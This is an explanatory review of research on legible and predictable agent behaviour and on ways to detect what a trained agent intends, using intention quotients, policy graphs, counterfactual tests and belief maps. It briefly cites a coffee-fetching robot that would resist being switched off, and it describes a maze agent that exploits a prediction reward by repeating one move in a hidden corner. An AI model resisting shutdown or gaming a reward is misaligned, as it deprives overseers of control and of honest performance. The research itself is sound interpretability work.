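A robot that spends most of its trip behind walls can inform people only while they can see it. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) lets the agent plan for this. The agent knows what the observer can see and keeps an estimate of what the observer believes. For each possible action, it works out what the observer would see next and updates the estimated belief by Bayes' rule. It receives a penalty that grows with the distance between this belief and the truth,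 so it plans for the observer's belief as well as its own position.

One of their simulated mazes has three possible goals, and the observer can see the agent only in a single row of squares or when it reaches its goal. An agent heading for the left-hand goal crosses the row at its leftmost visible square, then returns to that square several times before going on, because each appearance makes the observer more certain of its goal. An agent heading for the middle goal does much the same at another square, which adds about eight moves to a trip that could take about twelve. When the observer has only a 50% chance of noticing the agent in a visible square, the agent may choose a longer path with more visible squares.

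The modelled observer assumes that the agent is simply trying to reach its goal, so it takes each appearance as further evidence for that goal. But a person who saw a robot step in and out of a doorway four times might well conclude that it was stuck. Lepers and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, so nobody knows how people would react.

Another experiment rewarded the agent when the observer's best guess about its next action was correct. In one maze, the agent went to a hidden corner and kept choosing "down" forever. The observer believed the agent was somewhere else, where "down" was the sensible move, and so predicted every action correctly. Adding a small penalty for each move made the agent go to its goal.

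Planning of this kind is also slow. Even for a fixed number of steps, deciding whether any policy can reach a given score is PSPACE-complete, like solving Sokoban puzzles.

### Making the agent's path more regular

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) describes Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which trains an agent to follow a less random path without using a model of the observer. PARL measures randomness by the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next state, given the states so far, over a very long run. An agent that flips a fair coin at every step to choose between two squares has an entropy rate of one bit per step. If it flips the coin only at every tenth step, the rate is 0.1 bits per step, and if it always follows the same path, the rate is zero.

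When the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy rate is the long-run average of

$$l^{\pi}(s) = -\sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\,\log P_\pi(s' \mid s)$$

over the states the agent visits. $P_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ under its policy. PARL trains the agent to maximise its expected return minus $k$ times the entropy rate, so a larger $k$ means that the agent gives up more reward for a more regular path.

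Ordinary training methods can't use $l^\pi$ as a reward, because it depends on the whole policy and not just on the action the agent took. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it with a surrogate that measures only the randomness of the environment after a given action:

$$h(s,a) = -\sum_{s'} p_S(s' \mid s,a)\,\log p_S(s' \mid s,a)$$

The surrogate leaves out any randomness in the agent's choices, so it can underestimate the true entropy rate. For a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the two are equal. The researchers prove that at least one such policy minimises the surrogate, and that any that does also minimises the true entropy rate. Since the probabilities $p_S$ are unknown, the agent trains a world model and uses the logarithm of the model's squared prediction error as the penalty. In effect, it learns to avoid situations that the model predicts badly.

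They tested the method on a simulated highway, where the agent earned rewards for driving fast and lost some for collisions. With $k = 1$, the agent drove about 10% slower than one trained the same way without the penalty, and it stopped overtaking. It earned about 9% less reward per step, but its episodes lasted longer (29.6 steps against 24.4), so its total reward was higher (20.9 against 18.9). At a roundabout, the penalty made the agent drive faster. Traffic there was the main source of uncertainty, and the agent learned to drive through at a constant high speed to get out as soon as possible.

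Other drivers might not find this predictable. Jarne Ornia and colleagues define a predictable agent as one whose next state standard inference algorithms can easily forecast, and those algorithms can learn from many earlier runs. A robot that always turns around three times before a delivery has an entropy rate of zero, so an algorithm with enough data would forecast the turns perfectly, but someone meeting the robot for the first time would not expect them. The robot would score poorly on Dragan and Srinivasa's measure of predictability, because that measure compares behaviour with what people expect rather than with what the agent did before.

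Sokoban involves no chance, so the surrogate is zero for every action and gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. Any policy that always makes the same move in the same position counts as perfectly predictable, even if no person could foresee its next move.

### Working with a legible partner

Guessing a robot's goal from a video is easier than working beside it. For *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable (a direct reach) and functional (which only avoided collisions and could be very roundabout). The researchers measured performance on an order where the possible cups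 stood close together.

Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. But they did not finish the order significantly sooner, because some hesitated and looked back at the robot to check that they were right. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall.

If people rate a behaviour as predictable only after seeing it, their ratings are weak evidence that they foresaw it. In the study by Dragan and colleagues, participants tended to rate the legible motion as *more* predictable than the direct reach, and some described the direct reach as inefficient. The researchers suspected that people had decided afterwards that they had expected whatever was easy to work with. They then asked 16 other people online to imagine the robot's motion before seeing it, with no task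 to perform. These people chose the direct reach as the better match for what they had imagined about 70% of the time.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies legibility to cases where the person already knows the goal but can't tell whether the robot has understood it. The person steers a robot arm with a game controller, and the robot infers which object they want and helps to reach it. The robot favours movements that would be likely if the person wanted the inferred object and unlikely if they wanted the most similar alternative. It balances this against getting closer to the object.

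Fifteen people used the arm in 150 trials, reaching for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible assistance they steered 27% less, but trials took 12% longer (11.1 seconds against 9.9). They also rated the robot as more intuitive, with the average score rising from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. They may have steered less because they stopped once they saw that the robot had identified their target, but the researchers did not ask them during these trials which box they thought it had identified.

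In a separate simulation with 20 people, Liu and colleagues did pause each trial halfway through and ask participants which object the robot had inferred. Participants answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, which is close to guessing, 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with high legibility. The stronger setting did not improve their ratings of the collaboration, and some found it too assertive. Liu and colleagues warn that they did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should make such a mistake easier to notice, but the robot takes more control when it is confident, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

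Legible behaviour can also help software partners. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, a leader knew which item to collect next, a follower had to infer it, and both had to be present to pick it up. When the leader used PoL-MDP, the follower recognised the next item roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on large grids, and the pair finished significantly faster on five of seven grid sizes. In a second game, two hunters chased seven prey. The legible pair needed about 90 steps instead of 113 on the smallest grid, but had no advantage in capture time on the two larger ones. The paper suggests that legibility may also give opponents time to organise, but the prey only ran away and did not try to infer the hunters' intentions, so the result can't show whether an opponent would exploit legible behaviour.

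### Candidate goals and imaginary observers

Lost reward is the easiest drawback to measure, and designers can limit it with a weight or a cap. For many trained agents, the need for a list of candidate goals is a bigger obstacle. PoL-MDP needs a reward function and a set of Q-values for every goal on the list, and the regularisation method needs a trained policy for each. An agent trained to maximise a single reward has none of these for alternative goals. To make a Sokoban agent's next push legible, designers would have to list goals more specific than the overall one, such as moving a particular box to a particular target. Four boxes and four targets give 16 box-target pairs, each needing its own Q-values.

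The list of goals must also match the goals people have in mind. Even if an action rules out every goal on the list except the agent's own, people may still think the agent is pursuing one that the designers forgot to include.

Except for PARL, these methods depend on a model of the observer, and in most of the experiments that model was very close to the agent. Persiani and Hellström point out that the agent and the observer could have different Q-values, but their tests used the same ones for both, which assumes a very capable observer. If a push in Sokoban is useful for only one plan, the formula rates it as highly legible, but a person might have to solve the puzzle to notice. Yu and colleagues also found that people's guesses did not fit a model of an optimal agent, which is another reason to be cautious about this assumption. An inexact model can still be useful. Faria and colleagues'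 method assumed an observer with no memory and perfect Q-values, and people guessed better with it in a maze study.

### After the goal is clear

The legible reward in PoL-MDP compares only goals, so it doesn't directly reward an agent for showing how it will reach its goal. For example, a Sokoban agent might make it obvious that it is taking a particular box to the left-hand target, but an observer still wouldn't know which side it will push from, whether it will first move another box out of the way, or what it will do if the passage turns out to be blocked. A person standing in a robot's way may care much more about its route than its goal.

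Designers could shorten the gap by treating sub-goals as the candidates, so that each stretch of behaviour points to the next sub-goal. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, the leader does this with items of food. The follower can tell which item comes next from the direction in which the leader sets off, but has to wait until they have collected it before the leader's movements provide any evidence about the one after that.

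## What it means for a learned agent to intend something

To train an agent to show its goal, designers first have to write the goal down. An agent that has only learned to collect reward has no such written goal, so an observer has to work out what it is trying to bring about. Suppose a household robot always knocks over a vase on its way to the door. If it is trying to break the vase, it will go after the vase wherever people put it. If the vase is merely on the shortest route, moving it to a shelf will save it. The robot behaves the same way in both cases until someone moves the vase, so predicting what it will do in a rearranged room requires knowing whether it is trying to break the vase.

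### Aims and side effects

Philosophers distinguish intending something from wanting it. In Michael Bratman's account, which Agiollo and Omicini (2025) summarise in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, beliefs are what an agent takes to be true, desires are states of the world it would like, and intentions are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit. Desires may conflict but intentions must be consistent, so someone can want to spend the afternoon both at the beach and finishing a report, but can intend only one. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque titled their 1990 paper on the subject *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*. The agent chooses an outcome and sticks with it, without reconsidering at every step.

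An agent can also foresee an outcome without intending it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to burn anyway. So he intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

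Lawyers sometimes also count almost certain side effects as intended. The researcher Hal Ashton, from whom Ward and colleagues take several criteria, calls this indirect intent and separates it from direct intent, where the agent wants the result. Someone who bombs a plane to claim the insurance indirectly intends murder. Indirect intent matters for blame, but direct intent is more useful for prediction, because an agent will change its behaviour to secure an outcome it wants but not to secure a side effect.

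### What carries over to a trained network

Programmers have long built belief-desire-intention agents, which store their intentions explicitly, so an investigator can read them in the code, as Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. But a network trained to maximise reward contains no explicit list of intentions.

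Choice applies easily to the network, since its policy selects one action from several possible ones. Commitment can show in its behaviour, for example when it keeps working towards the same outcome after a setback. Belief and desire are harder to apply, because nobody can directly read what the network represents as true, and the reward function specifies what the designers wanted, which may differ from what the agent learned to pursue. Researchers have therefore proposed definitions of intention that are based on how the agent's behaviour relates to outcomes and don't require it to have a human-like mental state.

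### Agency and the intention quotient

Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat an intention as a state of the world that the agent acts towards, such as "the car has hit the pedestrian". They start with a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every transition. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes three probabilities of reaching the outcome from the current state. $P_{\max}$ is the probability under the policy that is best at bringing the outcome about, $P_{\min}$ is the probability under the policy that is best at avoiding it, and $P_\pi$ is the probability under the agent's own policy. From these they define

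$$\text{agency} = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \text{intention quotient} = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

Suppose that the highest achievable probability of the outcome is 0.9, the lowest is 0.1 and the agent's own is 0.7. Its agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its choices greatly affect how likely the outcome is. Its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75, so it acts much as an agent seeking the outcome would. If the highest probability were 0.71 and the lowest 0.69, the same 0.7 would be almost no evidence of intention, because the outcome would be about equally likely whatever the agent did.

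Over a whole run, the quotient is an average across states, weighted by the agent's agency in each. In his thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) adds a test of commitment: from some point in the run onwards, the quotient must stay high for as long as the outcome is possible but not practically certain. An agent therefore still counts as committed if it gives up an aim that has become impossible, or turns to something else once success is practically certain.

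Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They drew conclusions only when the average agency was at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more counted as evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The original run had a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, since no driver could have changed the outcome much. So they kept the movements of the car and pedestrian but varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck. With 20 variations added, the average agency reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, which counted as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian.

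This verdict was correct, because the researchers had programmed the driver to get to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it had the chance. A second driver, designed to be reckless, settled at a quotient of about 0.53, and the method reached no conclusion about it even after 100 scenarios. A third had a quotient of 0.14. The tests show that the measure can separate drivers with different designs, but the researchers left testing trained agents for future work. A neural network would first have to be translated into a policy for the model, and the model already had about 120,000 states in this small example.

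A harder test is whether the robot intends to break the vase. Suppose it receives 10 for reaching the door and loses 1 for each step. The shortest route takes six steps and knocks over the vase, while a detour of eight steps avoids it. One policy is certain to break the vase and another is certain to leave it whole, so the agency is 1. The robot always breaks it, so the quotient is also 1. Together, these values count as the strongest possible evidence that the robot intends to break the vase, even though breaking it has no effect on the robot's reward.

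An investigator can correct the mistake by trying other layouts. With the vase in a far corner, the robot ignores it, and the quotient at the start is 0. Averaging three such layouts with the original gives 0.25, low enough to count as evidence against intention. A robot that was aiming for the vase would still score 1. However, the investigator has to think of these layouts, because the automatic procedure from the car study would not find them. It keeps only variations in which the same movements still lead to the outcome.

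### Intention-aware policy graphs

A complete model of the environment is often unavailable. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, work from recordings of the agent's behaviour instead, without access to its network or its reward function. Their method has four steps:

1. The observer chooses a vocabulary of simple descriptions, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty", and a program translates every recorded state into it.
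2. The program counts how often each described state occurs, which actions the agent takes there, and what happens next. These counts form a graph in which described states are the nodes and the links between them carry probabilities.
3. The observer proposes "desires", each made up of a set of states and an action to perform there. For example, the agent might be holding soup at the serving hatch, where the desired action is to hand it over.
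4. For every state, the program computes the probability $I_d(s)$ that the agent will go on to fulfil desire $d$.

The last step works backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire at once. In every other state,

$$I_d(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, I_d(s')$$

If an agent carrying soup reaches the hatch 80% of the time and hands the soup over on 90% of those occasions, the value when it sets off is 0.72.

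The observer also sets a commitment threshold $C$, the lowest value of $I_d$ at which they will call the agent's behaviour intentional. Raising $C$ tends to improve reliability, which is how often the agent fulfils the intentions the graph offers, but lowers interpretability, which is the share of the time for which the graph offers any intention. For example, suppose an agent spends half its time in states where $I_d$ is 0.9, 30% in states where it is 0.6, and 20% in states where it is 0.2. With $C = 0.5$, interpretability is 80% and reliability is about 79%. With $C = 0.8$, interpretability falls to 50% and reliability rises to 90%.

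| Threshold $C$ | Time with an intention (interpretability) | Intentions fulfilled (reliability) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 90% |

A low threshold gives the observer an explanation for everything the agent does, but a third of those explanations are wrong. A high threshold leaves half of the behaviour unexplained.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it. They recorded 1,500 episodes for each graph and proposed three kinds of desire: putting the first onion in a pot, adding further onions, and serving soup. Only serving earns points, so the other two resemble sub-goals. In a cramped kitchen with one pot, the graphs showed that two agents trained together had divided the work completely, with one cooking and the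 other serving. In another kitchen, one agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass onions, and the graph revealed few intentions for it.

People can use the graph to answer three kinds of question about an agent. In one state, an agent in the cramped kitchen was holding a dish in front of a finished pot. The answer to *what* it intended was "to serve soup", with a probability of 0.505. The answer to *how* it would do this listed the steps of scooping up the soup, moving right, moving down and delivering, and the changes expected after each step. The answer to *why* it would scoop up the soup was that doing so raised the probability of serving by 0.08.

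Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also investigated why the agent was so unlikely to serve. Its partner was near the dishes and might have been fetching one. When the partner got stuck holding a dish, it stopped cooking, so about half the time the agent let the partner serve instead. A person watching would probably have expected the agent to serve, and been wrong nearly half the time. The researchers ran no studies with human participants, so it is unknown whether people find the answers helpful.

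The vase example shows two weaknesses. If an observer proposes "break the vase" as a desire, $I_d$ is 1 at the start, so the graph attributes that intention to the robot at any threshold. The "why" question also fails to distinguish the robot's aim from the side effect. By the formula above, the expected gains from the agent's actions in a state average to zero when weighted by how often it takes them, so an action it always takes in that state has an expected gain of zero. The robot never varies its actions, so none of its steps raises the probability of breaking the vase or of reaching the door.

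"Why not?" questions could separate them, but Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) write in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, a longer version of the work, that the graphs cannot answer such questions. The graphs record only what the agent did, so if it never took the detour, they don't show what would have followed.

### Fixing the outcome

The reasoning about Bob's insurance supplies the missing comparison. Ward and colleagues define an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. More formally, let $U$ be the utility the agent is trying to maximise, $\pi$ its policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $Y$ a set of outcomes. The agent intends $Y$ if, for some alternative,

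$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\,U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\,\big]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough.

Assume that $U$ is the robot's reward. The short route is worth 10 − 6 = 4. If the vase were going to break whatever the robot did, the detour would still be worth only 2, so the robot would keep to its route. This means it did not intend to break the vase. But if the robot were going to end up at the door whatever it did, it could stand still and collect 10, so it did intend to reach the door.

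The definition also covers means to an end. Suppose the vase blocks a corridor, and the robot has to spend one extra step smashing it. The short route is now worth 3, which is still better than the detour. If the vase were already broken, walking straight through would be worth 4, so the robot intends to smash it in order to reach the door. The intention quotient and the policy graph return 1 in both versions. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot, which intends to get the beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

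When an agent has several reasons for acting, the requirement that no smaller set of outcomes would explain the action keeps side effects from counting as intended. Alice gives to charity to help people, look good and reduce her tax, and the charity also adds her to its mailing list. All three benefits may be needed to explain why she gives, but the mailing list isn't, so it doesn't count as intended.

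Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its decision causes. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner can also count lucky outcomes as intended. Suppose a video recommender earns reward whenever the user keeps watching, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the recommender intends the user to fall asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, even though the recommender cannot influence it.

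Nobody can look up a trained network's utility or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version. The investigator guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, it intended the outcome. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to collect a coin. In earlier experiments, researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, guaranteeing that it would collect the coin, it still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin could not by itself explain its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was placed in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

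In the vase example, the investigator would break the vase before the robot sets off. If the robot takes the same route as before, the breakage was a side effect. This test doesn't require a complete model or a reward function, but the investigator must be able to change the environment, which someone watching a self-driving car in traffic can't do.

### Outcomes that nobody proposes

All three approaches require the analyst to choose which outcome to test. This is fairly easy after an accident, because the collision is the outcome in question. Someone trying to predict what an agent will do next has no such event to suggest an outcome. An analyst who tested the first CoinRun agent only for the coin would learn that the agent was not aiming for the coin, but not that it was heading for the end of the level.

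Policy graphs at least let an observer see where an explanation is missing. In the 2024 version, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend examining the states where the graph identifies no intention, and proposing new desires or changing the vocabulary. In one kitchen layout, an agent was never able to fulfil any of the proposed desires, so its behaviour remained entirely unexplained.

But the observer can also fill such gaps too easily. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that, with enough desires and a low enough threshold, an observer could probably find an intention for every state. An agent stuck in a corner would perfectly fulfil a desire to "stay put", but that explanation would be worthless. Ward and colleagues narrow the list in a more principled way by proving that an agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility.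 This rules out the mailing list, for example, but somebody has to draw the causal diagram first.

### Trying and failing

An incompetent agent can appear not to intend an outcome it is trying to bring about. In the example where the best probability is 0.9 and the lowest is 0.1, an agent that tries to bring the outcome about but succeeds only 30% of the time has a quotient of 0.25. By the thresholds in the car study, this is evidence that it did not intend the outcome. That conflicts with one of Ashton's criteria, that intent should not depend on success.

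Cano Córdoba gives three reasons why an agent might fall short of the best policy for an outcome it intends. Its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in an environment slightly different from the real one. He therefore requires only behaviour close to the best, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave a wide middle range in which their method reaches no conclusion. This range keeps an agent that falls moderately short from being wrongly judged to lack the intention, though an agent that falls far short could still be misjudged.

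It might help to compare the agent only with policies within its abilities. The method already lets the analyst exclude unrealistic policies, such as cars that stop when no pedestrian is near. If no policy within the agent's abilities could succeed more than 35% of the time, the same agent would score 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. But the result would then depend on the analyst's estimate of what the agent could have done, and a low enough estimate can turn evidence against intention into evidence for it.

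The behavioural test is less sensitive to the agent's failures. An agent that keeps missing its target still shows that it has an aim if it stops trying once someone else has hit the target. But the agent has to detect that the outcome has already happened, and one trained in a narrow range of situations may keep trying simply because it learned to.

### When the reward is not the aim

The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins, but it learned to run to the right. Anyone predicting its behaviour from the reward function would have been wrong as soon as the coin moved. The intention quotient, the policy graph and the behavioural test avoid this mistake because they don't use the reward function. The vase calculation doesn't avoid it, because it assumes that the robot is trying to maximise its reward. If the vase had stood beside the door throughout training, the robot might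 have learned to head for the vase, and inspecting the reward function would not reveal this.

Breaking the vase in advance might also mislead the investigator. If the robot uses the vase only as a landmark, it may lose its way once the vase is broken, and this change in behaviour would count as evidence that it had intended to break the vase. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under their behavioural definition, any system that adapts to a change may count as having intent. Their proof that this definition matches the original one covers only agents that respond optimally to every change, which trained networks often fail to do. Moving an intact vase would be a better test, because a robot that follows the vase without touching it is clearly not trying to break it.

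Ward and colleagues had a related difficulty with the language model GPT-4. It translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model intended to teach the user. The researchers suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm. Either effect would mean that the sentence changed more than the outcome.

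The first of these explanations concerns the model's beliefs, which also matter in a case that philosophers have discussed at length. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over and kills a pedestrian who happens to be his uncle. He caused the outcome he wanted, but he didn't intend to cause it by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. A method that compares only actions and outcomes can't make this distinction, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to find *evidence* of intention. In the robot's case, it would help to know whether the robot expected the vase to break. Belief maps, described in the next section, record some of what an agent expects to happen.

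## Explaining an action by the future the agent expects

A robot that always knocks over the vase on its way to the door may expect the vase to break, or it may have learned the route before anyone put a vase there, and its movements would look the same either way. To distinguish such cases, *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proposes recording, during training, which later events the agent's estimate of an action's value depends on. The paper cites the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. Most explanations of trained agents refer instead to something in the present situation.

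They call the recorded future the agent's intention, but it is only an expectation by the definitions in the previous section, because it includes side effects as well as aims.

### Two routes to the same reward

An ordinary Q-value does not show which future the agent expects. Suppose an agent makes two moves, each either up or down. The first move earns nothing, and the second earns a reward of 2 if it repeats the first or 1 if it doesn't. Without discounting, both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so an observer who knows only that the best first move is worth 2 can't tell whether the agent expects to finish at the top or the bottom.

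This example is a single counterexample, so it shows only that no method can recover the expected states from the values in every case. Yau and colleagues conclude from it, in their theorem, that no post-hoc interpretation is possible in any environment with more than one optimal policy. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, pointed out that the example doesn't support this broader claim.

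The theorem also doesn't rule out running the policy in a simulator. An observer who knows the rules and sees the agent go up can predict that it will go up again, because the next Q-values are 2 for up and 1 for down.

Simulation still can't show what the agent's estimate came from. Suppose the first move is now a single action, "go", and chance decides whether it leads to the upper or the lower branch. In training, one agent happened to land in the upper branch every time, and another in the lower. Both also practised the second move separately in each branch. Their Q-tables are identical, and a simulator would show both agents reaching each branch half the time. But the first agent learned its value for "go" entirely from the upper branch, and the second learned it entirely from the lower.

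Some policies do contain a lot of information about their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an approximate model of the environment can be extracted from any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, although the extracted model is less accurate. These proofs rely on giving the agent many different goals and seeing what it does, so they don't cover the agent in the two-move example, which has learned to pursue only one reward.

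### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues have the agent learn a second table alongside its Q-values to keep the information that the Q-values lose. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, this belief map $H(s,a)$ lists every state-action pair that could follow and how many times the agent expects to reach it. Later visits are discounted by the same factor $\gamma$ as later rewards.

Both tables change after every step:

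$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state $s'$, so the first line is the usual Q-learning update. The second line replaces the reward with $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$, a table with a 1 for the state-action pair the agent has just visited and a 0 everywhere else. The belief map therefore accumulates visits in the same way that the Q-value accumulates rewards.

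Multiplying each entry of a belief map by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives exactly the Q-value. The proof has three steps:

1. Before training, both tables contain only zeros, so they match.
2. Suppose they match before some update. The new belief map is $(1-\eta)$ times the old one, plus $\eta$ times the sum of the current visit and $\gamma$ times the map for the best next action.
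3. Multiply everything by the rewards. The old map gives $Q(s,a)$, the current visit gives $r$, and the next map gives $Q(s',a^*)$. The total is $(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*)]$, which is the new Q-value.

The tables therefore match after every update, however little the agent has learned, as long as the reward depends only on the state and action.

The next table shows this calculation for the first move up in the two-move example, over three training episodes with $\eta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$.

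| Episode | Moves the agent makes | Q-value of the first move up | Belief map for that move | Best second move after the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, down | 0 | up | down, for 1 |
| 2 | up, up | 1 | up, then down | up, for 2 |
| 3 | up, up | 2 | up, then up | up, for 2 |

Each move in the belief map has an entry of 1. Multiplying the entries by the rewards gives 0 after the first episode, 0 + 1 after the second and 0 + 2 after the third, which agrees with the Q-values. When the first move is down, the same training ends with a Q-value of 2 and the map "down, then down". The two first moves have equal Q-values, but their maps show different routes.

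After the second episode, the map doesn't match what the agent would do. The agent has just discovered the reward of 2, but its Q-value for the first move is still based on the old route. Under its current policy, the agent would go up twice and collect 2, while the map shows it going up, then down, for 1. The proof guarantees that a belief map matches the Q-value, which may be out of date.

A belief map could show whether the robot expected the vase to break, as long as the state description includes the vase. It would not show whether the robot *intended* to break it, because breaking the vase earns no reward of its own, whether it is a side effect or a way to clear a blocked corridor.

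### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three standard problems. The first was a simplified game of blackjack, in which the agent can only "hit" (take another card) or "stick" (stop), and loses if its cards total more than 21. After the agent had played 500,000 games, they examined its map for hitting on a total of 10 when the dealer shows a 7. The agent expected to keep hitting until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20, which makes sense because tens and face cards all count as 10.

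They then trained a weaker agent on a small, fixed set of recorded moves. For a total of 7 against a dealer's 5, they compared the agent's belief map for hitting with simulated games. The agent overestimated how often it would go bust, so it stuck too early. The belief map shows this mistaken expectation, whereas a simulation would show only that the agent sticks early.

In the second problem, cartpole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The researchers divided the cart's and pole's positions and speeds into 162 combinations, and the agent could tell only which combination it was in. Its belief map was much more spread out than a simulation from the same start. They attribute the spread to this grouping, which makes the agent's expectation cover all the positions that look alike to it. A simulation starts from one exact position and gives the same result every time,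 so it is better for forecasting that particular run.

In the third problem, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. At the start of a trip, the map showed several possible routes on top of one another, including the way to the passenger and the way back. As the taxi drove, these narrowed to a single shortest path.

Subtracting one action's map from another's shows how the agent expects the future to differ between the two actions. At one point the taxi's best action was to go east, with a Q-value of 7.71, and the second best was to go south, with 7.08. The maps showed two separate routes to the same goal. At another point, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck. In each case the Q-values alone would have shown only that one action was somewhat better.

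### When a network replaces the tables

A belief map has an entry for every possible later pair of state and action, and each present pair needs its own map. The taxi problem has 500 states and six actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries and a full set of belief maps has 9 million. In larger problems, a neural network has to estimate the maps, just as another network estimates the Q-values.

The guarantee then fails at the first step of the proof, because networks start from random weights rather than zeros. The later steps are also doubtful, because updating a network changes its output for many states at once instead of changing one entry by a known amount, as in a table, and two separate networks may not change in step. Yau and colleagues found that the network version still gave recognisable routes in the taxi problem, though the comparisons between actions were less clear. They warn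 that it could attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and someone might then make a harmful correction or blame the wrong party for an accident.

Saulières makes the usual distinction between intrinsic explanations, where people can read the policy itself, and post-hoc ones, which are produced after training. Belief maps fit neither category, because they make the policy no easier to read but have to be collected during training.

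The agent also doesn't use the map when it chooses an action. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) argue that predictions the agent doesn't use can't be relied on to explain its preferences. Their design makes the agent use its predictions. One network predicts quantities that people have chosen, such as how much fuel a spacecraft will burn and whether it will land safely. A second network calculates the Q-value only from those predictions.

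A preference between two actions then breaks down into parts that add up exactly to the difference in their value. Suppose firing the main engine is worth 5 more than coasting, made up of +6 for a safer landing, +3 for a steadier angle and −4 for fuel use. The safer landing alone outweighs the fuel use, so Lin and colleagues would offer it as the shortest sufficient explanation. The explanation depends on accurate predictions from the first network and on someone having chosen quantities that matter.

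Belief maps partly answer this objection when Q-values are stored in a table, because each map accounts for its Q-value exactly, even though the agent never uses the map. This answer does not hold for neural networks, where the maps no longer account for the Q-values exactly.

### When the agent expects its rewards

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show when they will happen. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an entry of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to reach a state in two steps or has a 90% chance of reaching it in one.

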